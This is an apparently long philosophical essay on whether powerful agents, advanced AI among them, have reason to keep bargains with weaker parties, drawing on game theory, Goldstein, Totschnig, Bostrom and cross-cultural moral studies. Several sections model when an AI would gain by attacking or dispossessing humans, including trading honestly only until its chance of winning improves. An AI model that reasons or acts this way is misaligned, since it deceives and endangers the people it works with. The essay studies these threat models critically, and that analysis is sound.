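If W is 100, c is 20 and trade is worth 70, an agent gains more from fighting than from trading only if v, its chance of winning, exceeds 0.9. With an 85% chance, it would expect 65 from fighting, so it would keep trading.

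Growing strength raises v, but it can change the other terms too. Better weapons reduce what an agent loses by fighting. Better technology lets an agent do more with the same land, which raises W. And an agent that can mend its own roof gains less from trading with a roofer.

| What changes | W | c | Value of trading | Force pays if v is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 70 | 0.9 |
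| Fighting costs less | 100 | 5 | 70 | 0.75 |
| The agent needs its partners less | 100 | 20 | 50 | 0.7 |
| The agent can make more of what it takes | 150 | 20 | 70 | 0.6 |
| All three | 150 | 5 | 50 | 0.37 |
| Trade becomes more valuable | 100 | 20 | 85 | no value of v |

The last row is the hopeful case. Strength can make trade more valuable. For example, a merchant with better ships can sell more of the town's wool. If the value of trade grows fast enough, the agent never has a reason to attack. The model doesn't guarantee this, because it depends on whether the agent's new abilities complement its partners' work or replace it.

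Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, draws a reassuring conclusion about AI systems that might be able to threaten humanity but could not be confident of success. The less likely an attack is to succeed, the less reason such a system has to attempt one. Using the figures in the first row, an agent with an even chance of winning expects 30 from force and 70 from trade, so it would attack only if it had a very unusual goal or a mistaken estimate.

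The penalty for failure matters as well. The formula subtracts the same amount whether the agent wins or loses, but a defeated attacker may also lose its freedom or its existence. If defeat means losing an extra 100, v has to exceed 0.95 before force is the better choice, and if it means losing an extra 900, v has to exceed 0.99. A cautious agent might therefore trade for a long time, but it might also be waiting for its chances to improve. If it expects them to, it does best to trade honestly until they pass the threshold.

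### What the weaker party can still offer

One reply is that the weaker party always has something to trade, even if the stronger party is better at everything. Economists explain this by comparative advantage. Suppose a powerful machine can mend ten roofs or weave a hundred blankets in a day, while a villager can mend one roof or weave two blankets. In the time the machine takes to mend one roof, it could weave ten blankets. If it gives the villager five blankets to mend the roof instead, it ends up with five more blankets, and she gets five for a day's work instead of the two she could have woven.

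The example compares hiring the villager with leaving her alone, but a strong agent could also get rid of her and take the land she lives on and the food she eats. If the machine could use them to run a loom that wove eight blankets a day, it would gain more than the five blankets it saves by hiring her. It would then trade only if getting rid of her would use up more than the extra three blankets. Hiring her also means explaining the job, waiting for her to finish and checking her work. If the machine is fast and she is slow, this could easily use up the five blankets.

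Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, suggest that people could offer advanced AI systems something other than labour. Human creativity, empathy and unpredictability, they think, might keep such systems interested in us and willing to continue granting us rights. For this to work, an AI would have to value these qualities and be unable to produce them more easily itself. It would also have to need us to be free, because otherwise it could value these qualities and still confine us.

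### The waste of fighting

The stronger party may also hold back because fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, explains this with a standard model in which two parties either divide a pot of resources or go to war for all of it. If war destroys a share d of the pot, a party with a chance p of winning can expect p(1 − d) of the pot from fighting. With even chances and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side can expect 0.4 of the pot, so any division that gives both sides more than that is better for both than war.

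This is a good argument for expecting peace between roughly equal parties, but the peace need not be fair. If the stronger side has a 95% chance of winning, it expects 0.76 from war and the weaker side expects 0.04. The weaker side would therefore accept a deal that left it with 5% of the pot. Extreme strength probably also makes war less destructive. If the stronger side has a 99% chance of winning and war destroys only 1% of the pot, it expects about 0.98 from war, and a deal could save only that 1%. For this reason, Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He says such models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills.

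Two sides may fail to reach a peace that would be better for both because they disagree about who would win a war. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard for people to measure and the two sides would have no past wars to learn from.

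The parties may also be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain once the balance of power changes. Suppose there is a pot worth 1 this year and another next year, and whoever wins a war now takes both, less a fifth. The stronger side has a 70% chance of winning now, so it expects 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 from war. If it waits, its chance will fall to 10%, and next year its rival will need to give it only slightly more than the 0.08 it could then expect from war. Even if the rival handed over all of this year's pot, the stronger side would get only about 1.08 in total. It therefore attacks now, although both sides would have done better under a bargain they could rely on.

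Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in AI capabilities would make this problem worse. A compromise that allowed AI systems limited self-improvement could itself shift the balance of power, since it would make them somewhat more powerful. The argument from waste is also less reassuring if bargaining fails. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the resulting losses may grow massively as the parties become more capable.

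### Other strong agents who are watching

A strong agent with nothing to fear from its victims may still care what its equals think. Suppose it would gain 10 more by seizing a weak neighbour's resources than by trading for them, but would lose 200 if other strong agents stopped dealing with it as a result. It should hold back if the chance that they would stop is above 5%. This is the same as the earlier condition about the chance of being caught, with other strong agents in place of the town.

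The other agents have to find out how the stronger party treats the weak. They must also take that treatment as evidence of how it would treat them, or mind for some other reason, which is doubtful. A baker who sees a farmer slaughter a pig does not conclude that the farmer will cheat him over flour. In Goertzel's two-class society, members of the upper class see one another exploiting the lower class every day and still deal honestly among themselves. Hume thought that people extend the rules of justice to other societies as they start to deal with them and see the advantage. On that account, the rules would not cover a newcomer until it had something to offer.

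The other strong agents have a selfish reason to object, because the seizure would make one of them stronger. They might join forces to prevent it, but they might just as well rush to take a share or agree on how to divide the spoils, as the European powers did when they negotiated rules for claiming African territory in the 1880s. That agreement was a cooperative norm among the strong, and it did not protect the people whose land they were claiming.

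### The possibility of meeting someone stronger

The strongest agent today may not be the strongest tomorrow. Goertzel gives the example of parents, who are much more capable than their small children but may one day have their nursing home chosen by them. This gives even a selfish parent a reason to be kind, provided that the child will remember and that the parent cannot, or does not want to, stop the child from growing up. But a ruler who expects a subject people to become powerful may prefer to crush them early, as in Goldstein's example of shifting power.

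The stronger party might instead come from outside. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that there may be a "cosmic host", powerful beings elsewhere whose preferences or agreements amount to norms. He argues that we may have moral and prudential reasons to create superintelligent AI that would respect those norms, and that caring only about the welfare of humans and other creatures on Earth may be unwise. Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* explains that the host might influence places it does not control, through norms or by modelling how others behave. An agent that takes this possibility seriously could have a reason to behave well even when it sees nobody else around.

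This would protect the weak only if the host existed, could reward or punish the agent, and cared how the agent treated weaker beings. A host might instead care only about keeping the peace among its own members, or it might prefer agents that use resources efficiently, in which case sparing a village of slow workers would count against the agent. *What can we say about the cosmic host* quotes Bostrom's acknowledgement that the cosmic host could include members with conflicting aims. A summary of the paper adds that the idea rests on assumptions about what aliens and advanced AI systems would want and whether they would come to think alike, and that these assumptions need better grounding. I would put little weight on the threat of punishment when it is so uncertain which behavior the host would punish.

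Another problem arises if each agent spares weaker agents because it hopes stronger ones will spare it. An agent that knew it was the strongest anywhere would have no such reason. The second strongest could foresee this and would gain nothing from a record of kindness, and the same reasoning would apply to each weaker agent in turn, much as cooperation unravels when two parties know which deal is their last. This unraveling does not start if no agent can ever be sure that it is the strongest. But an agent that fears a stronger rival also has a reason to gather resources quickly, and the weak may be the easiest to take them from.

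### An assurance game between humans and AI

Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, considers a possible period before either side is clearly stronger, when humanity and an artificial general intelligence are vulnerable to each other and might go to war. He argues that trying to keep the AI under control could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. According to Mossakowski and Grass, he treats the situation as an assurance game, another name for the stag hunt. Each side prefers peace to dominating the other, but each may attack for fear that the other will.

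Totschnig concludes that humanity's best option is to surrender first, as long as the chance that the AI has cooperative motives is above a moderate threshold. The stag hunt payoffs used earlier show why there is a threshold. If surrender is worth 2 to us when the AI is cooperative and 0 when it is not, and staying on guard is worth 1 either way, surrender is better when the AI is more likely than not to be cooperative.

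Calling this an assurance game assumes that the AI would prefer peace to domination, which is a strong assumption in the force-or-trade model. If we surrender, the AI's chance of taking what it wants rises to about 1, and its losses from doing so fall to about 0. When the prize is worth 100, the AI will then leave us alone only if peace with us is worth at least 100 to it. If peace is worth only the 70 it would gain by trading, it will take everything. Reassuring it that we are harmless, which is the right remedy for fear in a stag hunt, would then remove its last reason for restraint.

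Mossakowski and Grass reject surrender for a different reason. They think Totschnig's model is too static, since it gives each side one turn and leaves out ways people could show that they are willing to cooperate. They propose treating AI systems somewhat as good parents treat children, with strong guidance at first and a gradual, negotiated transfer of authority. They hope this will lead to a Berge equilibrium, in which each party chooses whatever is best for the other. In the merchant's game both parties would cooperate, because whatever the roofer does, he gets more if the merchant pays.

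They admit that current AI development meets none of the conditions for this. Each party would need to understand what the other wants, believe that the other is trying to promote its interests, and be able to detect and punish defection. They also accept that humans could no longer enforce an equilibrium once AI surpassed them. So they too rely on the AI's motives, and hope that it will develop moral norms of its own and want to follow them.

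Their evidence that such an upbringing is possible comes mainly from Cade, a system built on Anthropic's Claude. Over about three months, Cade's operator stopped approving all of its actions in advance. Cade logs conflicts between its trained tendency to comply and its stated positions. The log records six occasions when Cade complied without noticing at the time, and one when it held to its position. Mossakowski and Grass say it is not yet clear whether Cade will develop stable norms of its own. Cade has presumably never been able to overpower its operator, so its good behaviour so far is weak evidence of how a much stronger system would treat people who could not resist it.

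## From "useful to almost any agent" to "morally right"

Even if nearly every capable agent would keep its promises, the merchant could ask whether that makes it wrong for her to break one. In 2008 the blogger Roko Mijic proposed a theory that implies it might be. He thought that if most agents would find something useful, whatever their goals, then we should value it for its own sake. If his argument worked, an agent could have an obligation even when it had nothing to gain by meeting it.

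### Universal instrumental values

Mijic arrived at the idea of instrumental convergence independently of Omohundro and applied it to whole civilisations. Let U be a view of what is valuable in itself, and I(U) everything valuable as a means to it. One civilisation might want as many red-haired people as possible, and another as many prayers to Zeus. A larger population would help both, so both have a use for progress in physics, engineering, economics and communication. I(U) therefore includes progress in both cases, even though U differs.

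Progress requires knowledge and creativity. Nobody can predict who will have the next good idea, and people who think alike come up with fewer good ideas, so Mijic added diversity and some kinds of freedom to the list. He thought even an agent that wanted only paperclips would arrive at the same list.

So far the argument is only about means. Mijic then proposed that we adopt these "universal instrumental values" as our final goals, so that we want knowledge, creativity and freedom for their own sake, because most agents would want them as means to other goals.

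Such a morality is attractive because it seems not to depend on anyone's tastes. The philosopher William Frankena once listed things that people have thought good in themselves, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge and happiness. Someone who doesn't care about knowledge can ask why it is on the list, and may suspect that Frankena included it because philosophers like it. But the number of agents who would find knowledge useful doesn't depend on who counts them. If promise-keeping were useful to almost any agent, the merchant could not dismiss it as a rule that happens to suit roofers.

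### Which minds to count

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Mijic in August 2008. His first objection was that no act is universal, because for any act, some possible mind would not do it. For example, a mind whose only goal is that nobody press a green button will not press it.

This kind of dissent does not usually refute a moral rule, just as refusing to believe that 2 + 2 = 4 does not refute arithmetic. But Mijic's theory takes its content from what agents would do, so an agent that would do otherwise counts against it. He therefore has to rely on what most agents would do.

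Some acts may not be useful to even a majority of agents. Suppose the green button sends free energy to a hospital. An agent that wants people to be happy presses it, and an agent that wants them to be miserable doesn't. Every goal has an opposite like this, so if opposite goals count equally, no majority favors pressing. Gallow's argument about the agent with random desires used the same symmetry. If the button instead sends the energy to whoever presses it, a majority favors pressing, including both of these agents, since each expects to use the energy for its own purposes. Acts that make the agent itself more powerful are therefore much more likely to be favored by a majority than acts that help a hospital.

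Yudkowsky accepted that a large majority of minds would press a button that gave them free energy. His second objection was that "most" means nothing until someone decides how much each possible mind counts, and that decision can determine whether most minds share a value. Suppose respecting property would be useful to 90% of agents with modest aims but only 20% of agents with very ambitious aims. If a value must be useful to two thirds of all agents to qualify, respect for property qualifies only if agents with modest aims make up at least two thirds of the total.

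Each obvious way to set the weights creates a problem for Mijic. If only existing agents count, a company could change what is right by manufacturing a billion machines whose goal is to make paperclips. If all possible goals count equally, Gallow's results suggest that few of the familiar means will serve a large majority of them. Weighting goals by how likely people and their machines are to have them would probably restore much of the convergence, but the theory would then depend on what people happen to want, which it was supposed to avoid.

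### Driving with no destination

Yudkowsky's third objection was that someone who pursues a means for its own sake loses the purpose that made it worth pursuing. Driving is useful for buying chocolate, getting to dinner parties and even buying more cars. Almost any intelligent agent will sometimes need to travel. On Mijic's theory, we should therefore value travel for its own sake, and we would drive around with no destination.

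The mistake also distorts ordinary decisions. Suppose the merchant can sell her wool for 10 in a nearby town, or for 9 in a town four hours further away. If she cares only about the money, she goes to the nearby town. If she also values each extra hour on the road at 0.5, the distant town is worth 11 to her, so she goes there and earns 1 less. She has counted travel twice, once because it gets the wool to market and once for its own sake.

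People do come to want for its own sake something that began as a means. This isn't absurd, and it is often harmless. Someone may learn to drive to get to work and come to enjoy it. Natural selection plausibly gave us our love of food and our concern for status because these helped our ancestors reproduce, and we now want food and status whether or not we have children. But people who enjoy driving do so because of what driving is like for them. It would be odd to make driving a final goal after learning that most possible minds need transport.

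The paperclip machine that Miller and colleagues described had a better reason to adopt honesty as a final goal, because others would then trust it. But that reason is instrumental, and it does not apply to a merchant whose goals nobody can discern.

### Who finds the argument persuasive

Yudkowsky's last objection was aimed at the claim that Mijic's theory was more objective than its rivals. He illustrated it with imaginary creatures called Pebblesorters, who care only about gathering pebbles into heaps of the correct size. A heap is correct if it contains a prime number of pebbles. A Pebblesorter who proposes a heap of 91 will give up the idea as soon as another says "13 and 7", because 13 × 7 = 91. Whether 91 is prime does not depend on anyone's opinion, but the answer gives the rest of us no reason to break up a heap of 91 pebbles.

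The question of how many agents would find knowledge useful has a single correct answer once somebody has fixed the weights and defined knowledge exactly. Mijic took the answer as a reason to change his final goals. A machine that wants paperclips could agree with him about the number and carry on making paperclips, because its goals don't depend on how many agents find a means useful. Yudkowsky thought the argument moved Mijic because humans evolved to feel that a valid argument should persuade anyone, and so to admire whatever looks universal.

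This removes the advantage over Frankena's list. If someone defines health precisely, the question of how much health there is in a village also has a single correct answer. People care about that answer because they care about health, just as Mijic cared about his because he cared about universality. A supporter of Mijic could correctly say that every moral theory has this problem, since for any argument, some possible mind will be unmoved by it. The objection therefore doesn't show that his theory is worse than the others, but it undermines his case for preferring it, which was that it escaped the problem.

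Mijic answered that Yudkowsky's standard was impossible to meet. As Mijic reconstructed the argument, a moral theory is objectively right only if every possible computer program would output "I agree" when given the theory as input. Some program outputs "I disagree" for every input, so no theory is objectively right. Mijic rejected this definition. He thought other criteria, rooted in reality, could single out some systems of values as special, and he suggested calling these "objectively canonical" instead of objectively right.

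The reconstruction was not quite fair, because Yudkowsky thought a theory could be right without persuading every mind. He said he would keep answering moral questions by the standards people mean by the word "right". He asked whether universal instrumental values could persuade every mind because Mijic seemed to claim this sort of universality for them.

Calling the values canonical also doesn't show that they are good. Mathematicians call a choice canonical when the structure of a problem singles it out, so that people working separately would all make it. Universal instrumental values might be canonical in this sense if the problem of choosing weights had a natural solution. But the largest prime factor of 91 is also singled out by the structure of a problem, and it has no moral significance.

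After long thought, Mijic conceded most of the point. He wrote that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, which one could reject like any other. He now thought objective morality was nonsense, and that although one could probably rescue the idea of canonical values, it was not clear who would care. He still considered the exercise useful because it spelled out an attitude common among technology enthusiasts. He had also never wanted anyone to build an AI around a new philosophical idea like his, and recommended using the values people already have.

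### Wanting the same thing for oneself

An exchange on Mijic's blog raised a different difficulty. Mijic had written that a very large collection of agents might end up agreeing about the right thing to do. Someone called Carl replied that they would not, because their final goals would still differ. If X wants as much suffering as possible and Y wants as much pleasure as possible, both have a use for resources, but X wants agents like X to have them and Y wants agents like Y to. X would rather have 3 units of power while Y has none than have 5 units each.

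Mijic answered that his wording had been ambiguous. He meant that each agent, considered in isolation, would arrive at the same notion of the right thing to do. This is accurate, but it concedes Carl's point. X and Y would both conclude that they should gather resources, but each would want them for itself, and if both acted on this they would end up fighting over the same mines.

This difference alone does not disqualify a rule from being moral, because some ordinary moral rules work the same way. If every parent should look after their own children, two parents who follow the rule have different aims and may compete for the last place at a school. But people usually also expect morality to offer some guidance on how to settle the competition. "Pay what you owe" determines whether the merchant or the roofer should have the money, while under "gather resources" each of them should take it.

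### What else most agents would find useful

Mijic's list includes appealing items such as creativity and freedom but omits driving, which meets his test at least as well. Yudkowsky suspected that Mijic had never applied a fixed procedure. He thought Mijic felt that driving was the wrong sort of thing and looked for a reason to exclude it, but didn't look for a reason to exclude creativity.

One reader of the exchange raised a worse example than driving, pointing out that destroying every agent with different goals would also be useful for almost any goal. Another answered that animals seldom try to wipe out the rest of their own species, because they would lose too much by fighting and usually have better things to do. That is a fair reply about evenly matched rivals, but an agent's reason to hold back can disappear as it grows stronger, as the earlier comparison of force and trade showed.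 On Mijic's theory, then, whether it would be right to destroy weaker agents could depend on how much the stronger agent would lose by doing it.

The pleasant items, such as freedom, are also less secure than they seem. Other people's freedom is useful to a paperclip maker only while it depends on them for new ideas. A machine that does its own research doesn't need anyone else's creativity, and one that relies on inventive engineers may still have no use for free miners. It could also forbid the engineers to stop making paperclips and still get their ideas, as long as they were free to disagree about how to make them.

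Promise-keeping has a similar problem. If capable agents converge on a policy about promises, it is probably the sensible knave's policy of keeping them except when he can gain by breaking them. If we adopted that policy as a moral principle, the merchant should keep the money.

If a defender accepts everything that most agents would find useful, the theory will sometimes recommend theft and killing. The defender could instead accept promise-keeping and creativity and reject theft and killing, but that requires a standard other than usefulness, and that standard would then determine what is morally right.

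The most promising standard is that everyone must be able to follow the rule at once. All the merchants in a town can keep their promises, but they cannot all succeed in eliminating one another. This standard excludes many bad rules, and it does not seem to reflect anyone's particular preferences. But it is still a moral standard, and an agent strong enough to eliminate its rivals does not need rules that everyone can follow. It also allows some bad rules, since everyone in the town can burn wool each autumn or obey a custom that gives the merchants most of the profit. And if the standard can identify promise-keeping as right by itself, showing that most agents would find promise-keeping useful adds little.

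### Agreement among sixty societies

Convergence might instead be evidence of what is right without making it right. This more modest claim avoids most of these objections. When three surveyors measure a hill separately and get the same height, their agreement is a good reason to believe the figure, though it does not make the hill that high. Likewise, if societies with different histories all came to approve of paying debts, they might have noticed something true about it.

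In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for this kind of agreement in anthropologists' records. They were testing the theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morality consists of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of living together. They used game theory and evolutionary biology to distinguish several such problems, and predicted that every society would consider behaviour that solves any of them morally good.

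They used a sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, some of it by a trained ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year and had a working knowledge of the language. Searches of the archive produced 3,460 paragraphs about morality from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and decided whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

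In the final set, 961 of the 962 judgments about cooperative behaviour were favourable. The table shows how many of the 60 societies had at least one favourable judgment of each kind.

| Behaviour | Problem it addresses | Societies |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | Disputes over possession | 54 |
| Helping family | Sharing resources among relatives | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Coordination | 44 |
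| Returning favours and injuries | Free riding | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | Contests, for the weaker side | 35 |
| Bravery | Contests, for the stronger side | 32 |
| Dividing disputed goods | Bargaining | 9 |

The only unfavourable judgment came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk approved of respecting property. The merchant's debt belongs in the fourth row because the researchers counted paying debts and fulfilling contracts as returning favours.

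Many of the missing judgments probably reflect incomplete records rather than indifference, because societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven values. The figure for dividing disputed goods is low partly because the coding was strict. The third coder had counted general praise for sharing, but the researchers excluded it because they often could not tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or strangers.

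The score of 961 out of 962 overstates the agreement. Coders could record approval of property because a paragraph mentioned "property rights", and the searches looked for terms such as "mutual aid". *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns that databases of this kind have systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. Still, an anthropologist would surely have mentioned it if a society despised people for paying their debts, so the score is good evidence that few societies, if any, condemn these behaviours in general.

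It is weaker evidence that morality is only about cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review, objects that the theory neglects disgust and ideas of purity. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' article, the psychologist Paul Bloom adds that people everywhere moralise about sex and care how others treat the dead. Bloom also asks what would count against the theory. Under the theory, a society can condemn cooperation that undermines some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another to rob a bank. Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk thief by saying that one cooperative value had overridden another. If exceptions can be explained in these ways, few could refute the theory.

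### What the societies agreed about

The content objection applies to this list as well as to Mijic's. Returning injuries includes taking revenge, and Curry and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge and 90 of 168 regarded vengeance by a victim's relatives as legitimate. They instructed coders to treat respect for property as not stealing, "from your group at least". They also mention that societies varied a good deal in who could own what and that some allowed people to own one another, so a slave owner who returned his neighbour's runaway slave would be respecting property.

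If agreement between societies is evidence that a practice is right, it supports deference and revenge as well as paying debts. Someone who accepts that evidence for debts but rejects it for revenge may well be right, but needs another way to tell which practices are right. The study also did not measure how strongly people held each value or what they did when values conflicted. The researchers' impression was that some societies put family above group and others did the reverse. Two societies can both approve of honesty and loyalty and still disagree about whether to report a dishonest brother.

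Agreement between unconnected societies does help to separate useful rules from arbitrary ones. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can sustain almost any rule in a single society, but unconnected societies have no reason to settle on the same pointless rule. One town might burn wool every autumn while another bans a kind of hat. When distant societies all approve of paying debts, the most likely explanation is that the practice helps people in all of them.

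This inference requires societies that reached their rules separately. If a hundred villages inherited a rule from the same ancestors, they are closer to one observation than to a hundred. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce this problem, though they acknowledge that some of it remains. The study also covered only humans, whose ancestors had lived in groups for millions of years, so we can learn little from it about what an agent that never needed company would approve of.

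### Whether evolution explains the agreement away

Suppose the surveyors never looked at the hill and all copied their figure from the same old map. Their agreement would be evidence only of what was on the map. Some philosophers think evolution explains our moral agreement in a similar way. Vlerick writes in *Better than Our Nature?* that our moral faculties come from a contingent process, and that it is hard to see why such a process would have given us beliefs that match independent moral truths. If it did not, our moral beliefs seem to lack an objective justification.

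Richard Joyce and Sharon Street published challenges of this kind in 2006. In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) group them with other sceptics and explain the reasoning by comparing moral belief with religious belief. On one account, belief in watchful gods spread because it made people cooperate. If so, people would have believed in gods whether or not any existed, and their belief is no evidence that gods exist. In the same way, if moral beliefs spread because they helped people cooperate, people would have held them whether or not there were any moral facts.

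Street challenged moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks about them. She argued that a realist has to say whether selection pushed our ancestors towards the moral truth. If it did not, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were anywhere near the truth. If it did, the realist has to explain how knowing moral truths helped people to have children. A simpler explanation is that people who cared for their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not caring for children was good.

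The challenge shows only that widespread approval may be poor evidence that paying debts is right, which leaves open whether it is. Suppose you think paying debts is as likely to be right as not, and then learn that societies everywhere approve of it. Suppose also that you would have expected this approval with 95% probability if paying debts were right, and with 90% probability if it were not, because selection would have produced the approval anyway. Your confidence that paying debts is right should then rise only from 50% to about 51%. If the second probability were 30% instead of 90%, your confidence should rise to 76%.

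The size of the second figure depends on what moral facts are. If they are independent of human cooperation, it is hard to see why selection would have been sensitive to them, and the second figure should be close to the first. If they are partly facts about cooperation, the second figure could be much lower, since people would have been less likely to approve of a practice that made cooperation harder. Science alone cannot settle what moral facts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* similarly warns that scientific explanations of morality often rely on controversial, unstated philosophical assumptions.

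### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

Sterelny and Fraser answer the sceptics by defending the second possibility. They argue that moral thinking evolved partly to keep track of which practices support cooperation. People who seemed trustworthy got better partners, and the most reliable way to seem trustworthy was usually to be trustworthy. As societies became more complicated, people could no longer settle every question about property or the division of labour as it arose. They began to rely on one another's usual behaviour and to resent departures from it, and these expectations became norms.

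On this account, a moral truth is a rule that belongs to one of the best available sets of norms. A set of norms is good if following it would produce large gains from cooperation and distribute them well enough to keep people cooperating. There may be several such sets, depending on a group's size and how its members live. But no one gets to decide whether a set of norms would have these effects, and a whole society can be wrong about it. The town that burns its wool, for example, may believe that its custom makes everyone better off.

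Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of moral thinking, which they compare to ancient astronomy. Sailors in the ancient Mediterranean were wrong about almost all of the general facts, including what the planets were and which bodies orbited which. Yet they could recognise particular stars and steer by them, and people could tell the time and the season from the sky. They could do this because they were responding to something real. If the length of the day had varied with the seasons in some other way, they would have noticed.

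That test separates astronomy from religion as the sceptics explain it. If belief in watchful gods makes people cooperate, it does so whatever the gods are like, and nobody would have noticed if the details were wrong. Moral beliefs would pass the test to the extent that people would have stopped approving of a practice if it had started to wreck cooperation. Sterelny and Fraser think moral beliefs pass in part. Some norms help people coordinate without matching any independent fact, as the meanings of words do, and others may serve mainly to mark who belongs to the group. Those norms do not track facts about cooperation, so agreement about them would mean less.

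A blog post, *morality and evolution 2 moral facts*, accepts much of this account but asks why the facts in it are moral. Cooperation benefits social creatures, but that is a fact about those creatures; intelligent reptiles with almost no social life might do worse by cooperating. And when people say that murder is wrong, they do not normally mean that a ban on murder belongs to an efficient set of norms. Sterelny and Fraser could reply that people long ago did not mean H₂O when they talked about water, although H₂O is what they were talking about. This is a reasonable reply about the meaning of words. But the moral facts it defends matter to us because we are creatures that live by cooperating, so they fall short of the universality that attracted Mijic.

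Sterelny and Fraser say that the best norms divide the gains from cooperation appropriately and so keep cooperation stable. If "appropriately" means fairly, the account relies on a standard of fairness that it has not derived from cooperation. If it means only well enough to keep everyone taking part, some unfair customs will count as appropriate. One is the custom that let the merchant cheat the roofer every second year. It keeps both taking part, and their combined average of 5.5 is not far below the 6 they would get by always being honest.

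Sterelny and Fraser expect fairness to do reasonably well, because few people can count on belonging to an elite and a fair society is a tolerable outcome for nearly everyone. That seems right for people who need one another and are not sure where they will end up, but it does not cover a party that already knows it is the stronger one. In Goertzel's imagined two-class society, the upper class could have excellent norms for dealing with one another and large gains to share, and we could not tell from the facts about cooperation whether the lower class should have been included.

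## Whether a norm has authority over an agent it does not serve

Suppose that none of the mechanisms described so far applies to the merchant. The roofer has left the country for good, and nobody else knows about the debt. No one can read the merchant's intentions, and she feels no guilt. Counting everything she cares about, keeping the money is worth 5 to her and paying is worth 3. Does she still have a reason to pay? If not, does she wrong the roofer by keeping the money?

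### What the knave gives up

Hume gives the knave more of an answer than his concession suggests. He says that knaves often break their own rules: they plan to cheat moderately and in secret, then take an unusually tempting chance and lose their reputations for good. A careful knave can heed this warning, but Hume adds that even knaves who are never caught are "the greatest dupes", because they have given up the satisfaction of looking back on their own conduct in exchange for "worthless toys and gewgaws", although the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and health, cost very little.

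This is a good argument for some people. A young merchant may value the roofer's money at 5 because she forgets how she will feel each evening under the roof he mended. If that discomfort outweighs the extra 2, she has miscalculated, and Hume can point this out. He can also reassure honest people that they are not missing much. But he cannot persuade the merchant in this example, because her 5 already allows for any discomfort. Hume says only that someone like her has lost "a considerable motive to virtue" and will probably act accordingly.

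Hume imagines a man with "full power of modelling his own disposition" and asks which desire he would choose as the basis of his happiness. Hume recommends benevolence, because it is pleasant to feel and wins other people's goodwill, while success in greed or ambition makes them jealous. This gives an agent that wants to be happy a reason to become kind, but not a machine that wants only paperclips. Even kindness would not guarantee that a merchant paid the roofer, since she might give the roofer's money to a hungry neighbour.

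Allan accepts that no appeal to self-interest will convince every free-rider. He considers J. L. Mackie's suggestion that people can realistically choose only between general practices, because the consequences of single acts are too uncertain to plan around. Mackie compares this to an election in which a good candidate needs to win by only one vote. The surplus supporters could have spent the day on something more useful, but they have no way to arrange this, so they must all vote. In the same way, someone who wants the benefits of honesty may have to accept its occasional disadvantages. Allan replies that people manage exceptions quite well. Some devout Catholics use contraception, some environmentalists litter, and a convicted thief can be a dependable friend.

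He also thinks that someone who cannot convince the knave can still criticise him. In Hume's view, a man who calls another his enemy speaks only for himself, but if he calls him vicious, he takes up a point of view that he expects everyone to share. From that point of view, the merchant's indifference to treachery is a bad trait because it harms other people. Her neighbours can condemn it, and Allan thinks blame may discourage others from becoming like her. He leaves the remaining cases to the law, though no court will hear of the debt in this example.

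### Whether profit can establish a duty

Hume doubted that a moral theory could be useful unless it showed that every duty serves the person who has it. The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard thought that trying to show this was a mistake. Others shared his views, as Hurka (2014) points out in *Underivative Duty*, but he often stated them more forcefully than anyone else.

Prichard's *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912) begins with someone who finds that his duties require sacrifices and asks why he should do them. Philosophers have often answered that he will be happier if he does. Prichard objects that this answer, even if it succeeds, "only makes us want to keep" our engagements. If Hume convinced the merchant that peace of mind was worth more than the money, she would pay, but his argument would not show whether she owed it. In a later essay, Prichard (2002) adds that anyone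 who ties duty to interest must conclude that our only duty is to do what benefits us.

The other usual answer is that paying is good, either in its results or in itself. Prichard thinks anyone can tell that the sense of owing a debt does not come from the comfort the money will bring the creditor. The merchant might do more good by giving the money to someone poorer, but she would still owe it to the roofer.

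It does not help to say that paying is good in itself, either. He argues that when we call an act good in itself, we are thinking of its motive. If the motive is a sense of duty, the agent already believes she has the duty, so that belief cannot come from the act's goodness. If the motive is a generous desire, the act's goodness cannot produce a sense of obligation, because we cannot feel obliged to do something purely from desire. In his view, whether an act is right does not depend on its motive, so someone who pays her bills only because she is afraid of the county court has still done what she ought to do.

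Prichard concludes that we grasp obligations directly, as we grasp that a three-sided figure must have three angles. He thinks argument can help only by supplying missing facts about the act. If a stranger asks why the merchant should send money abroad, we can tell him that she promised to pay the man there for mending her roof. If the stranger understands this and still demands proof that she ought to pay, Prichard calls the demand illegitimate.

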